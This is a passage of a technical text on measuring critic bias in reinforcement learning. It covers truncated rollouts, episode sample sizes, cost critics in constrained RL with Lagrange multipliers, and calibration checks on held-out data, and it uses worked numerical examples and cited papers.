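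They then varied the size of the ensemble and the number of critics from which the most pessimistic estimate was taken. A larger ensemble generally gave a steadier average bias, a lower spread and better performance. Taking the most pessimistic of more critics pushed the average bias further below zero, until the critic became so pessimistic that learning suffered. These results are decent but not conclusive evidence that a uniform error does less harm than an uneven one, because a larger ensemble also changes the training targets in other ways.

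With only one rollout per state, the critic's error can't be separated from the randomness of that rollout. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Value Underestimation and Overestimation with Realistic Actor-Critic*, therefore used repeated rollouts. They executed the policy to collect 100 state-action pairs, sampled 20 without replacement, and used 20 rollouts of up to 1,500 steps. If each sampled pair gets its own 20 rollouts, one measurement can take 600,000 simulated steps. Their agents trained for only 300,000 steps on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, so this test is practical in a simulator but hardly on a physical robot. If the 100 pairs are consecutive steps of a single episode, the measurement also covers only a small part of the agent's behavior.

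Their method, RAC, trains a family of policies with different degrees of pessimism and tests the one that performs best. In each evaluation they compared 12 policies by their average return over 10 episodes. The winner's average is subject to the selection effect described earlier. If the 12 policies were equally good and individual returns had a standard deviation of 20, it would be about 10 too high. A tester who reused it as the realized return would underestimate how much the critic overestimates returns, so the winner needs fresh rollouts to measure its realized return.

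Li and colleagues found that REDQ's bias stayed negative, while the version of RAC built on SAC moved slowly from underestimation to overestimation without losing performance. The sign of the average bias is evidently not enough to predict an agent's performance. Li and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, define the true value as the standard discounted return, even though the critics learn from targets with an entropy bonus. Unless the rollout returns include the bonus, it accounts for part of the reported bias, which might matter when that bias is close to zero.

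Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, adapted the procedure of Chen and colleagues to Q-learning, where no separate actor defines the policy. They ran the policy that always picks the action with the highest predicted reward, which let them estimate bias during training. They did this every 10,000 steps in five simplified Atari games, with ten training runs per method. For DQN and Double DQN, each estimate used ten episodes that started from states in the replay buffer. DQN's predictions were far too high. Double DQN's were lower but still too high, which they suggest may be because its two networks aren't independent.

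Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, also found that Double DQN still overestimates, which they attribute to the correlation between its two estimators. They train two separate value functions, as in the original Double Q-learning. Across 57 Atari games, this reduced overestimation further and outperformed Double DQN on 47. The method also updates less often relative to the data it collects and copies its networks at longer intervals, so the reduced overestimation may not be the only reason it performed better.

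### Rollouts that stop too early

A simulated robot could walk forever, but the tester has to stop at some point. If no step costs more than $c_{\max}$, a rollout of $T$ steps omits at most

$$\frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}\, c_{\max}$$

The limit is the discounted sum of the maximum step cost over every step after the cutoff. The table gives it in multiples of the maximum step cost.

| Steps in the rollout | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ |
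|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6 | 905 |
| 200 | 13.4 | 819 |
| 500 | 0.66 | 606 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 368 |

At a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the tester needs 688 steps to keep the omitted cost below 0.1 step costs. A thousand steps are therefore more than enough at that discount factor, but far too few at 0.999.

When costs are positive, stopping a rollout early hides a critic's optimism. Suppose each step costs 1 indefinitely, so the true discounted cost is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and the critic predicts 87. The discounted cost over a 200-step rollout is 86.6, so the critic looks almost perfect although its prediction is 13 too low. With positive rewards, stopping early makes the realized return too low, so an accurate critic looks too optimistic.

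A time limit biases the comparison even when episodes are long, if the tester uses every visited state as a starting point. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the realized cost covers 1,000 steps from the first state but only 100 from the state at step 900. With a cost of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the true cost from each state is 100, but the realized costs average 90.1 over all the states in the episode. A perfect critic would then appear to overestimate by 9.9, or 11% after normalization.

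None of this applies when the task ends naturally, because a robot that has reached its dock incurs no further costs. When a time limit ends the episode, Kuznetsov and Filchenkov recommend running extra steps, without training on them, so that late states get as many steps as early ones. The tester can also discard starting states too close to the end, but this leaves the later part of the task untested.

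A shorter test stops the trajectory early and adds the critic's own prediction at the cutoff to the realized total. The total then contains part of the error that the test is meant to measure. Waltz and Okhrin use such totals, over a window of 32 steps, to adjust a training setting that controls how high the predictions are. Suppose a critic overestimates every state by 10 and $\gamma = 0.99$. From the first state in the window, the measured gap is only 2.75, because $10 \times 0.99^{32} = 7.25$ of the error returns through the final prediction. From the last state, the gap is 0.1. The average over the window is about 1.5, so the measurement misses about 85% of the bias. This may be tolerable when the gap only has to show which way to adjust a setting. Waltz and Okhrin found the method practical because it doesn't require full episodes, but they used full episodes for their published bias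 figures.

### How many episodes

Suppose a tester working in reward units runs 50 episodes, takes one difference from each, and finds a mean of +4 with a standard deviation of 20. The standard error is $20/\sqrt{50} \approx 2.8$, and the 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to 9.5. The critic might overestimate by 9 or have no bias. If 200 episodes gave the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would be 1.2 to 6.8.

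Differences taken at every step are not independent, because states in the same episode share most of their future. If the robot falls at step 180, the fall lowers the realized return of every state before it. With 200 steps per episode, the tester has 10,000 differences. If these also have a standard deviation of 20, treating them as independent gives an interval of 3.6 to 4.4, which is much too narrow.

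Waltz and Okhrin show that positive correlation within a sample has much the same effect as a smaller sample. One of their examples is a series of 100 values in which each value has a correlation of 0.75 with the one before. By their formula, its mean is about as uncertain as the mean of 15 independent values.

The sample size is therefore the number of episodes. A simple method is to average the differences within each episode and calculate the standard error from those averages. This gives short episodes as much weight as long ones, which can change the mean. For example, if one episode has 10 states with an average difference of +10 and another has 990 states with an average difference of 0, the mean of the two averages is +5, but the mean over all 1,000 states is +0.1. A tester who wants the mean over states can estimate its uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole episodes at random,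 with replacement, and recalculating the mean each time.

Even with thousands of episodes from one trained agent, we measure the critic's bias for that agent only. A claim about a training method also requires several training runs, and the sample size is then the number of runs, not the number of episodes. Chen and colleagues, for example, found that the critic's bias in SAC at 20 updates per step varied considerably across five runs.

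If the simulator can return to a chosen state, the tester also has to decide how many rollouts to spend on each start. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the critic's true error across starts and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the realized cost from a single start. With $N$ independent starts and $m$ rollouts from each, the variance of the mean difference is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\right)$$

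Suppose $\tau = 10$, $\sigma = 20$ and there is time for 400 rollouts. Twenty starts with 20 rollouts each give a standard error of 2.4, while 400 starts with one rollout each give 1.1. Spreading the rollouts over many starts therefore estimates the average bias more precisely. Repeated rollouts from the same start are useful mainly for measuring how much the error varies.

### Errors that cancel

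A critic can be inaccurate even when the mean difference between predicted and realized costs is zero. If its error is +10 in half the states and −10 in the other half, the bias is zero but every prediction is wrong by 10. An agent that minimizes predicted cost will then prefer the states with an error of −10, even when the others really cost up to 20 less. A critic that underestimates every cost by 5 has a larger bias but ranks the same states correctly. The root mean square error combines the mean and standard deviation into a single measure of accuracy, which is 10 for the first critic and 5 for the second. It doesn't show which critic has the more harmful kind of error, so testers still need to report the mean and standard deviation separately.

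The spread of the differences between predicted and realized costs also includes random variation between rollouts. If realized costs from the same start have a standard deviation of 20, even a perfect critic shows a spread of 20 with one rollout per start. Averaging 20 rollouts per start reduces this to $20/\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$. The tester can estimate the variance due to chance from repeated rollouts and subtract it. If the average differences per start have a standard deviation of 6, the variance of the critic's own error is roughly $36 - 400/20 = 16$, a standard deviation of 4. When both the environment and the policy are deterministic, one rollout per start is enough and no correction is needed.

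Even the corrected spread is an imperfect indicator of bad decisions. An agent without search compares actions within one state, and the rollouts usually test only the action it chose there. Suppose the critic's error is +10 for every action in one room and −10 for every action in another. The spread is large, but the critic ranks the actions within each room correctly. Another critic might have an error of only 1 on the chosen actions but rate a much better action so poorly that the agent doesn't try it. To detect this mistake, the tester has to start some rollouts with actions that the policy rejected.

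## When the predicted cost must stay under a limit

An agent with a cost limit needs a critic that predicts costs accurately as well as ranking actions correctly. If the limit is 25, an error of 4 can make the critic predict a cost of 23 when the realized cost is 27, so the agent exceeds the limit while the prediction stays below it.

### Two critics and a multiplier

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps reward and cost separate. A delivery robot might earn a reward for each parcel and incur a cost each time it bumps into furniture. The designer sets a limit $d$ on the cost, and the trainer looks for the policy that solves

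$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected discounted sums of reward and cost. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, trainers usually learn one critic for the reward and another for the cost. They combine the two with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price on cost, and train the policy to maximize

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$$

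Between policy updates, the trainer adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d)\right)$$

Here $\hat J_c$ is the predicted cost and $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises when the predicted cost exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't. Methods that alternate between these two updates are called primal-dual methods.

Wu, Tang and colleagues point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the reward critic and the cost critic need different kinds of accuracy. A reward critic can be far from the true values and still improve the policy if it ranks the actions correctly. The absolute level of the cost critic's predictions matters because the trainer compares them with a fixed limit. Adding 4 to every cost prediction changes the multiplier, even though it doesn't change which policy is best at a given multiplier.

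The error is harmless if the constraint has no effect. When the highest-reward policy has a cost of only 15, the multiplier still goes to zero whether the cost critic predicts 11 or 19.

### A prediction on the wrong side of the limit

Suppose the limit is 25, the policy's true cost is 27 and the critic predicts 23. The multiplier is 1 and the step size is 0.05. The trainer should raise the multiplier to 1.1, but because the prediction is 2 below the limit, it lowers the multiplier to 0.9. Training then penalizes cost less, and the next policy incurs more of it.

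Suppose the true cost rises by 1 for every 0.1 the multiplier falls, and the critic always underestimates it by 4.

| Update | Multiplier, biased critic | Predicted cost | True cost | Multiplier, accurate critic | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 23 | 27 | 1 | 27 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 24 | 28 | 1.1 | 26 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 24.5 | 28.5 | 1.15 | 25.5 |
| 3 | 0.825 | 24.75 | 28.75 | 1.175 | 25.25 |
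| Eventually | 0.8 | 25 | 29 | 1.2 | 25 |

With the biased critic, the multiplier stops changing once the predicted cost reaches 25, although the true cost is 29. Under a limit $d$, a constant bias $b$ makes the policy settle at a true cost of $d - b$, so a bias of −4 has the same effect as raising the limit by 4.

The policy trained with the biased critic also earns more reward, so anyone who looked only at reward would prefer that critic. Between costs of 25 and 29, each extra unit of cost adds between 1.2 and 0.8 units of reward, for a total of 4 units.

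The accurate critic's policy also exceeds the limit early in training, so violations at that stage are weak evidence of a biased critic. The evidence is much stronger if the true cost stays above the limit while the predicted cost is at the limit.

If the bias were known and constant, the trainer could lower the limit to 21. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) considers the opposite correction, raising the limit when a learned cost function is known to overestimate, and warns that this doesn't guarantee a safe policy. A critic's bias also changes as the policy changes, so a correction measured for one policy may be wrong for the next.

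The multiplier can move the wrong way even with a perfect critic if the trainer averages the critic's predictions over the wrong states. Wu and colleagues update the multiplier using a batch from the replay buffer, which also contains experience from older policies. Suppose 40% of the states in the batch come from older, more cautious policies and have a true cost of 20 under the current policy, while the rest have a true cost of 27. The average is 24.2, which is below the limit, so the multiplier falls. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) smooths such batch estimates with a moving average before using them, which reduces noise but not bias.

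A single multiplier also pools all states into one constraint, as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so it can't guarantee that any particular state is safe. If half the starting states cost 5 and the other half cost 45, the average is 25 and the policy satisfies the limit. Some newer methods learn a separate multiplier for each state. These methods need the critic to be right about individual states, so an average bias of zero is weak evidence that the critic is accurate enough.

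### How far cost critics underestimate

Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag, a version of soft actor-critic with a cost critic and a multiplier. During training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted costs and subtracted this average from the critic's estimate. On both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the agent satisfied the constraint poorly.

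They attribute the underestimation to the selection effect described earlier, which arises here whenever the multiplier is positive. They also argue that learning from data from older policies makes it worse.

Methods that learn only from the current policy's data show the same bias, so old data can't be the whole explanation. Gao, Ding and colleagues tested two of these methods in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025). Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) keeps each new policy close to the previous one and solves the constrained problem approximately within that region. PID Lagrangian adjusts the multiplier according to the current violation, the accumulated violation and the trend. Gao and colleagues compared each critic's predictions for various states with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes of the current policy.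 Both critics consistently underestimated the cost across several simulated tasks.

Episodes in these experiments last up to 1,000 steps, so a single measurement can take a million steps, a tenth of the 10 million used to train each agent. Both papers plot the bias over training but give no table of values, so their results are stronger evidence for the direction of the error than for its size.

The comparison also depends on which states the predictions come from. In the simulated running tasks that Wu and colleagues used, the cost is the robot's speed, so a robot that starts from rest probably incurs less discounted cost from the start of an episode than from mid-run. Comparing predictions for mid-run states with realized costs from the start would therefore tend to hide underestimation.

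The limit also has to use the same discounting as the critic. If a robot incurs a cost of 1 on 25 evenly spaced steps out of 1,000, its undiscounted cost is 25, but its discounted cost at $\gamma = 0.99$ is only about 2.5. For a constrained agent, a useful measure besides the average bias is how often the predicted and realized costs fall on opposite sides of the limit.

The tester should also specify whether the limit applies during training. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) requires the agent to stay within the limit both while it collects data and in later tests. An agent that explores with random actions may stay within the limit in tests after exceeding it throughout training.

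### Raising the estimate where critics disagree

Wu and colleagues' correction is to train several cost critics and use an upper confidence bound, the average prediction plus a multiple of the spread:

$$\hat Q_c^{\text{UCB}}(s,a) = \text{mean}_i\, \hat Q_c^i(s,a) + k \cdot \text{std}_i\, \hat Q_c^i(s,a)$$

The critics have the same architecture and learn from the same data, but start from different random weights. If their cost predictions for an action differ, the trainer treats the cost as uncertain and uses a higher estimate.

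Suppose four critics predict 20, 22, 24 and 26 for the policy whose true cost is 27. Their mean is 23 and their standard deviation is 2.24. With $k = 2$, the bound is 27.5 and the multiplier rises, as it should. With $k = 0.5$, the bound is 24.1 and the multiplier still falls. Wu and colleagues used $k = 2$ to demonstrate the method on its own, and $k = 0.5$ for all but one task in their full experiments.

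Comparing the bound with the realized costs of executed episodes tests this correction directly. Here, a small positive gap is the desired result, because an upper bound should be somewhat above the realized cost. Wu and colleagues found that the bound overestimated the cost on their example tasks with $k = 2$, and that constraint satisfaction improved.

Their full method, called CAL, adds a penalty that changes the multiplier used in the policy update to

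$$\tilde\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \lambda - \rho\,(d - \hat J_c^{\text{UCB}})\right)$$

where $\hat J_c^{\text{UCB}}$ is the average of the bound over the batch and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. This makes the policy respond immediately when the bound crosses the limit, and it reduced oscillations considerably. As training went on, the critics agreed more and the bound approached the realized cost.

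The penalty also makes the policy respond immediately to a wrong prediction. With $\lambda = 1$, $\rho = 10$ and a bound of 24.1, $\tilde\lambda$ is zero, so the policy update does not account for cost even though the true cost is 27.

More importantly, critics can agree and still be wrong. If all four critics predicted 23, the bound would fall to 23 whatever the value of $k$. A tester should therefore compare both the mean and the bound with the realized cost. If the mean is far too low and the bound is about right, the bound will stay that way only while the critics keep disagreeing.

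Wu and colleagues observed a related failure in PointButton2, where a simulated robot has to press the right button while avoiding obstacles. Early in training, the upper bound didn't overestimate the cost as intended. They attribute this to sparse costs, which make the values harder to learn. Critics trained on few collisions may all predict low costs, in which case their spread adds little to the bound.

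Without the margin ($k = 0$), the agents violated the constraint much more often, and on PointButton2 and CarButton1 they never settled on a policy that satisfied it. Wu and colleagues also gave competing methods more training updates per environment step. This raised those methods' rewards but didn't improve constraint satisfaction, so undertrained critics were probably not the only cause of their violations.

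### Adding cost near remembered hazards

In MICE, Gao and colleagues instead store unsafe states, where the previous policy incurred a cost, and add a cost $c^I$ to any state that resembles them. They call $c^I$ an intrinsic cost, but it is a learned correction, unrelated to the fixed intrinsic cost in LeCun's design.

To compute it, the trainer finds the stored states nearest to the current one, usually ten, and takes

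$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\xi}{l_i^2 + \xi}}$$

where $l_i$ is the distance to each stored state and $\xi = 0.001$. Before normalization, the added cost is about 3.2 if all ten stored states match the current state exactly, 0.95 if they are at a distance of 0.1, and 0.1 if they are at a distance of 1. The critic's target then becomes

$$c + \beta c^I + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

The measured bias controls the weight $\beta$. If $\epsilon_n$ is the predicted minus the realized cost at update $n$ and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the new weight is

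$$\beta_{n+1} = \max\left(0,\ \gamma^n\left(\beta_n - \frac{\alpha\,\epsilon_n}{c^I}\right)\right)$$

Suppose $\beta_n = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $c^I = 1$. If we ignore the factor $\gamma^n$, a bias of −4 raises the weight to 0.9 and a bias of +4 lowers it to 0.1. Here, comparing predicted and realized costs serves as a diagnostic and also changes the critic's training targets.

Gao and colleagues again checked the result with 1,000 episodes. MICE predicted much higher costs than the uncorrected critics did, and its bias was close to zero. They also tried the paired critics from Fujimoto and colleagues' TD3, using the higher of the two predicted costs. On two navigation tasks, this reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it. They attribute the remaining underestimation to correlation between the two critics. MICE had less bias than the paired critics and satisfied the constraint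 better.

A bias near zero is harder to interpret for MICE than for an ordinary critic. If the realized costs exclude the added cost, a critic that fitted its targets perfectly would overestimate them. A bias of zero would then mean that the added cost roughly offsets the remaining underestimation, and predictions might still be too high near remembered hazards and too low elsewhere.

The reduction in violations doesn't prove that underestimation caused them. Adding cost makes the constraint stricter, which would reduce violations even with a perfect critic. Gao and colleagues' theoretical bound on the next policy's cost is lower than CPO's by the discounted sum of the added costs.

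Their best evidence against this explanation is an experiment that replaced the added cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. The policies performed worse, and a constant of 5 produced more violations than a constant of 3. Where the method adds cost therefore seems to matter, but it is odd that a larger constant increased violations, so training instability may also have contributed.

The factor $\gamma^n$ makes the added cost disappear over time, which Gao and colleagues need for their proof that the critic converges to the true values. If the formula is taken literally, the factor is below 0.007 by the 500th update at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the correction fades even if the critic still underestimates the cost.

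### What caution costs

When the critic overestimates cost, the policy leaves part of the allowance unused. If the critic in the earlier example predicted 4 too much instead of 4 too little, the policy would settle at a true cost of 21. It would earn 5.6 less reward than the limit allows, because each unused unit of cost would have added between 1.2 and 1.6 units of reward.

An agent is more likely to stay within the limit if its critic overestimates cost. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure so that an agent explores more carefully. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) checked this kind of critic on a double integrator, a simple system whose true safety values are known, and found that it understated safety, as intended.

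Wu and colleagues found that a larger $k$ generally lowered the cost, but that too large a value also reduced reward. Results in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) show how severe the loss of reward can be for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Guo and colleagues normalize rewards so that 0 is the worst episode in the dataset and 1 is the best, and costs so that anything below 1 is within the limit. CPQ uses deliberately pessimistic cost predictions, while their method, DRCORL, combines an upper confidence bound with a penalty for straying from the behavior policy.

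| Simulated robot | CPQ reward | CPQ cost | DRCORL reward | DRCORL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −1.01 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.71 | 14.7 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Walker2D | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

On Ant, CPQ incurred no cost but got less reward than the worst episode in its data. On HalfCheetah, its cost was almost 15 times the limit, so pessimistic training doesn't guarantee safety. DRCORL did better on all four robots, but it differs from CPQ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the upper confidence bound.

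Pessimistic estimates do less harm when they apply only to doubtful actions. In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) generate examples of unsafe actions and of actions missing from the dataset, then train the critics to overestimate these actions' cost and underestimate their reward. This leaves more of the allowed cost for familiar, safe actions, provided the classifier correctly identifies the unsafe ones.

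Wu and colleagues also tried CAL on a commercial advertising platform, where a bidding policy had to maximize advertisers' payments while meeting their targets for return on investment. The platform updated each policy only once a week. In the last two weeks of the four-week trial, CAL brought in more than twice the payments of the next-best method and had the lowest violation rate, though that rate was still 17% to 18%. The trial didn't measure the critics' bias.

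### Rare, large costs

Suppose one episode in 100 ends in a crash with a discounted cost of 2,700, and the rest cost nothing. The average cost is 27, as before. But a test of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no crash. The realized average is then 0, and a critic's prediction of 23 looks much too high. If the test contains two crashes, the realized average is 54 and the same prediction looks much too low.

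The standard deviation of the episode cost is about 269. The standard error is therefore 27 with 100 episodes and 8.5 with 1,000, and both are too large to tell 23 from 27. The tester would need about 72,000 episodes to bring the standard error down to 1. Only 100 episodes would be enough if the standard deviation were 10.

Training has the same problem. With 1,000 steps per episode, only one step in 100,000 records a crash, so a random batch of 256 steps includes a crash about once in 390 batches. In the other batches, every observed cost is zero, and the critic learns about crashes only through its own predictions for later states. When a batch does include a crash, it produces a very large error and a large update. The trainer then sets the multiplier from these unstable predictions.

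This matters even when costs are small. In the navigation tasks of *SB-TRPO* (2025), the agent incurs a cost of 1 only when it touches a hazard. According to the paper, most updates therefore give little information about near misses, which makes perfect safety harder to learn.

One remedy is to use a cost that occurs more often. *AutoCost* (2023) tried assigning a cost to every step that brought the agent closer to a hazard. CPO quickly learned to avoid all violations, but it earned less reward. A tester would also have to check the actual violations separately, because the critic no longer predicts them.

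*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) spreads an episode's cost over its steps while keeping the total the same. This gives the critic more informative targets without changing an undiscounted constraint, but it does change discounted costs. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 10 after 100 steps counts as 3.7, but the same cost spread evenly over them counts as 6.3. A tester who used the original costs for the rollouts would find a gap of 2.6 even if the critic predicted the redistributed costs perfectly.

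An average can also hide the risk the designer cares about. A policy that always costs 25 and one that costs 2,500 in one episode out of 100 and nothing in the rest both satisfy a limit of 25. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) therefore trains its critic to predict the distribution of costs and limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst outcomes. Over the worst 10% of episodes, this average is 25 for the first policy and 250 for the second. It measures rare disasters better than the overall average does, but it is no easier to check, because a test of 1,000 episodes would contain only about ten high-cost episodes.

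## Checking calibration on held-out data

A critic whose average bias is zero can still underestimate the cost of the plans a planner prefers. To find such errors, a tester groups cases by predicted cost and compares predicted with realized costs within each group. The cases should come from held-out data, which was not used to train the critic or choose the policy.

### Why the training data can't test the critic

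Suppose ten routes each cost 10 on average, but the cost of a single run varies randomly with a standard deviation of 4. A flexible critic trained on one run of each route can memorize the ten recorded costs, so comparing its predictions with those same runs shows no error. The planner picks the route with the lowest predicted cost. That prediction averages 10 − 1.54 × 4 ≈ 3.8, but the route still costs 10 on average. Only new runs can reveal this mistake, because the prediction matches the chosen route's recorded cost.

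The same thing happens, more mildly, whenever someone uses the test data to make a choice. If a designer trains 20 critics and keeps the one with the smallest error on the held-out runs, that error is probably smaller than the critic's error on new runs would be, because it is partly due to luck. The usual solution is to divide the data into three parts: one for training, one for choosing or correcting the critic, and one for the final test.

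The tester should assign whole trajectories, rather than single steps, to the training and held-out parts. Suppose a crate blocks the delivery robot on one trip and adds 30 to the realized cost from every earlier state on that trip. If the tester splits the steps at random, about half of that trip's steps might go into the training data. The critic can then learn to recognize the trip, perhaps from the light in the lobby, and correctly predict the extra 30 for the held-out steps. It would look accurate in the test but be no better at predicting the next trip. Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, randomly assign 80% of trajectories to training and 20% to validation. Trips that share the same crate should all go into the same part.

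Held-out trajectories record the costs incurred under the behavior policy, so they can directly test a critic that estimates that policy's costs, but not one that estimates a different policy's costs.

### Building a calibration table

To build a calibration table, the tester:

1. Freezes the critic and records its prediction for each held-out case.
2. Records the realized cost that followed, using the same policy, costs and discounting as the critic's training targets.
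3. Sorts the cases by prediction and divides them into groups, often of equal size.
4. Averages the predictions and the realized costs in each group.
5. Subtracts the average realized cost from the average prediction.

Here is a table with three equal groups:

| Group | Average predicted cost | Average realized cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| High | 10 | 8 | +2 |
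| All cases | 5.67 | 5.33 | +0.33 |

The overall bias is +0.33, which means the critic slightly overestimates cost on average. But the planner searches for plans with low predicted costs, and the critic underestimates those by 1. If the planner always finds a plan from the low group, the realized cost is 50% higher than predicted.

We would expect a noisy critic's low predictions to be too low and its high predictions to be too high. A straight line fitted to the three groups has a slope of about 0.62, so predictions that differ by 1 correspond to average costs that differ by only about 0.62. A tester can correct the critic by replacing its predictions of 2, 5 and 10 with 3, 5 and 8. The correction keeps the predictions in the same order, but it can still change the planner's choice when some plans finish within the lookahead.

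Using more groups shows more detail but makes each average noisier. With ten equal groups and similar variation in each, the standard error of a group's difference is about three times that of the overall bias. Squaring the differences to get a single score also prevents chance differences from canceling. If each group's difference has a standard error of 2, even a perfect critic gets an average squared difference of 4.

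A good calibration table doesn't show that the critic can tell states apart. A critic that predicted 5.33 for every case above would be perfectly calibrated but useless for planning.

Calibration on the behavior policy's data also may not carry over to the plans the planner chooses. Suppose the critic predicts a cost of 2 for each of 100 held-out cases, of which 80 cost 1.5 and 20 cost 4. The average is 2, so the critic looks perfectly calibrated on this group. But if the planner mostly chooses plans like the 20 that cost 4, its realized cost will be about twice the prediction. A tester who can run the planner should therefore build a second table using only the plans it chose.

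### Calibration without full rollouts

Sometimes the tester has only single steps, or trajectories from a policy other than the one the critic is about. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose comparing each group's average prediction with its average Bellman target instead of its average realized cost. In cost units, a critic $V$ is Bellman calibrated for a policy $\pi$ if

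$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[c + \gamma V(s') \mid V(s)\right]$$

The expectation is conditioned on the prediction, not the state. Among all states for which the critic predicts 6, the Bellman targets must average 6, but individual targets may be higher or lower. With $\gamma = 0$, the target is the immediate cost, and the condition becomes ordinary calibration.

The delivery robot's critic shows how weak the condition is. It predicted 6 for both the lobby and the corridor, where the Bellman targets were 6.4 and 5.6. These targets average exactly 6, so the critic is perfectly calibrated on this group, although the realized costs were 10.9 and 11. The only calibration error is at the ramp, where the critic predicted 4 and the target was 10, so a tester with no data from the ramp would find no error.

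When the data come from a different policy, the observed action may not be the one that $\pi$ would take. Van der Laan and Kallus handle this with a doubly robust target, which combines a model of the expected targets with a correction from the data:

$$\hat Y = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\hat q(s,a) + \hat w(s,a)\left(c + \gamma V(s') - \hat q(s,a)\right)$$

The sum averages $\hat q(s,a)$, the estimated mean Bellman target after action $a$, weighting each action by how often $\pi$ takes it. For the action in the data, the second term multiplies the difference between the observed target and the estimate by $\hat w$, the estimated ratio of $\pi$'s probability of taking that action to the behavior policy's.

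Suppose a state has two actions, left and right, with average Bellman targets of 4 and 10. The policy $\pi$ takes each half the time, so the correct answer is 7. The behavior policy goes right only 20% of the time, so the correct weight for going right is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the model is correct for left but estimates 8 for right, its average under $\pi$ is 6. The correction adds 0.2 × 2.5 × (10 − 8) = 1 on average, which brings the answer to 7. If the tester mistakenly used a weight of 2 for going right, the answer would be 6.8. The bias depends on the product of the weight error and the model error, so it disappears when either the weight or the model is correct.

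Van der Laan and Kallus also remove the bias that comes from squaring noisy differences. They multiply each case's difference between target and prediction by the average difference for cases with similar predictions, estimated without using that case. The noise in the two factors is then independent, so it averages out instead of adding to the score.

Their main theorem limits how wrong the critic can be about the true value $V^\pi$:

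$$\|V - V^\pi\| \le \frac{\sqrt{K}}{1-\gamma}\left(\text{Cal}(V) + \min_g \|g(V) - V^\pi\|\right)$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the root mean square over the states in the data, and $\text{Cal}(V)$ is the Bellman calibration error, the root mean square gap between predictions and average targets. The last term measures lost information, which is the error that remains after the best possible function $g$ has converted each prediction into a new one. If the critic predicts 5 for two equally common states with costs of 2 and 8, $g$ must give both states the same value, and the best value, 5, leaves an error of 3 in each.

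The coverage factor $K$ depends on how far the policy moves from the states in the data:

$$K = \left((1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\sqrt{r_t}\right)^2$$

The ratio $r_t$ is the largest value, over all states, of how common a state is after $t$ steps divided by how common it is in the data. The steps follow a simplified process that, before each step, replaces the current state with a random one that has the same prediction. If the mix of states in the data stays the same under the policy, every $r_t$ is 1 and so is $K$. If some state is four times as common at every later step as in the data, $K$ is close to 4 and the limit on the error doubles. If the process reaches states absent from the data, $K$ is infinite and the theorem puts no limit on the error.

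The guarantee is loose even with perfect coverage. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a calibration error of 0.1 allows a value error of 10 when the critic has lost no information.

### Correcting the predictions

The same comparison can also repair a critic. Van der Laan and Kallus sort states into groups by their original predictions, replace each group's prediction with its average Bellman target, recompute the targets and repeat. For the robot, the first pass raises the ramp's prediction from 4 to 10 but leaves the lobby and corridor at 6. On the second pass, the corridor's target is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 and the lobby's is still 6.4, so their shared prediction rises to 8.7. After more passes, it settles at 10.91, close to the true costs of 10.9 and 11.

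They tested this on recorded data from Hopper, the simulated hopping robot. They first trained critics with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which estimates a fixed policy's cost or reward from stored data by repeatedly fitting the critic to Bellman targets from a frozen copy of itself. For each of 20 random splits, they used 60% of the trajectories to train the critic, 20% to fit the correction and 20% to test it. They repeated this for eleven policies, training 220 critics in all.

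The recommended version chooses the groups by fitting an increasing step function to the targets. It reduced the calibration error to 0.787 of its original value on the simple squared measure and to 0.771 on the measure that removes noise. The mean squared Bellman error, which compares predictions with targets case by case, barely changed, at 1.002 of the original. The error in estimating each policy's overall return barely improved, to 0.978 of the original.

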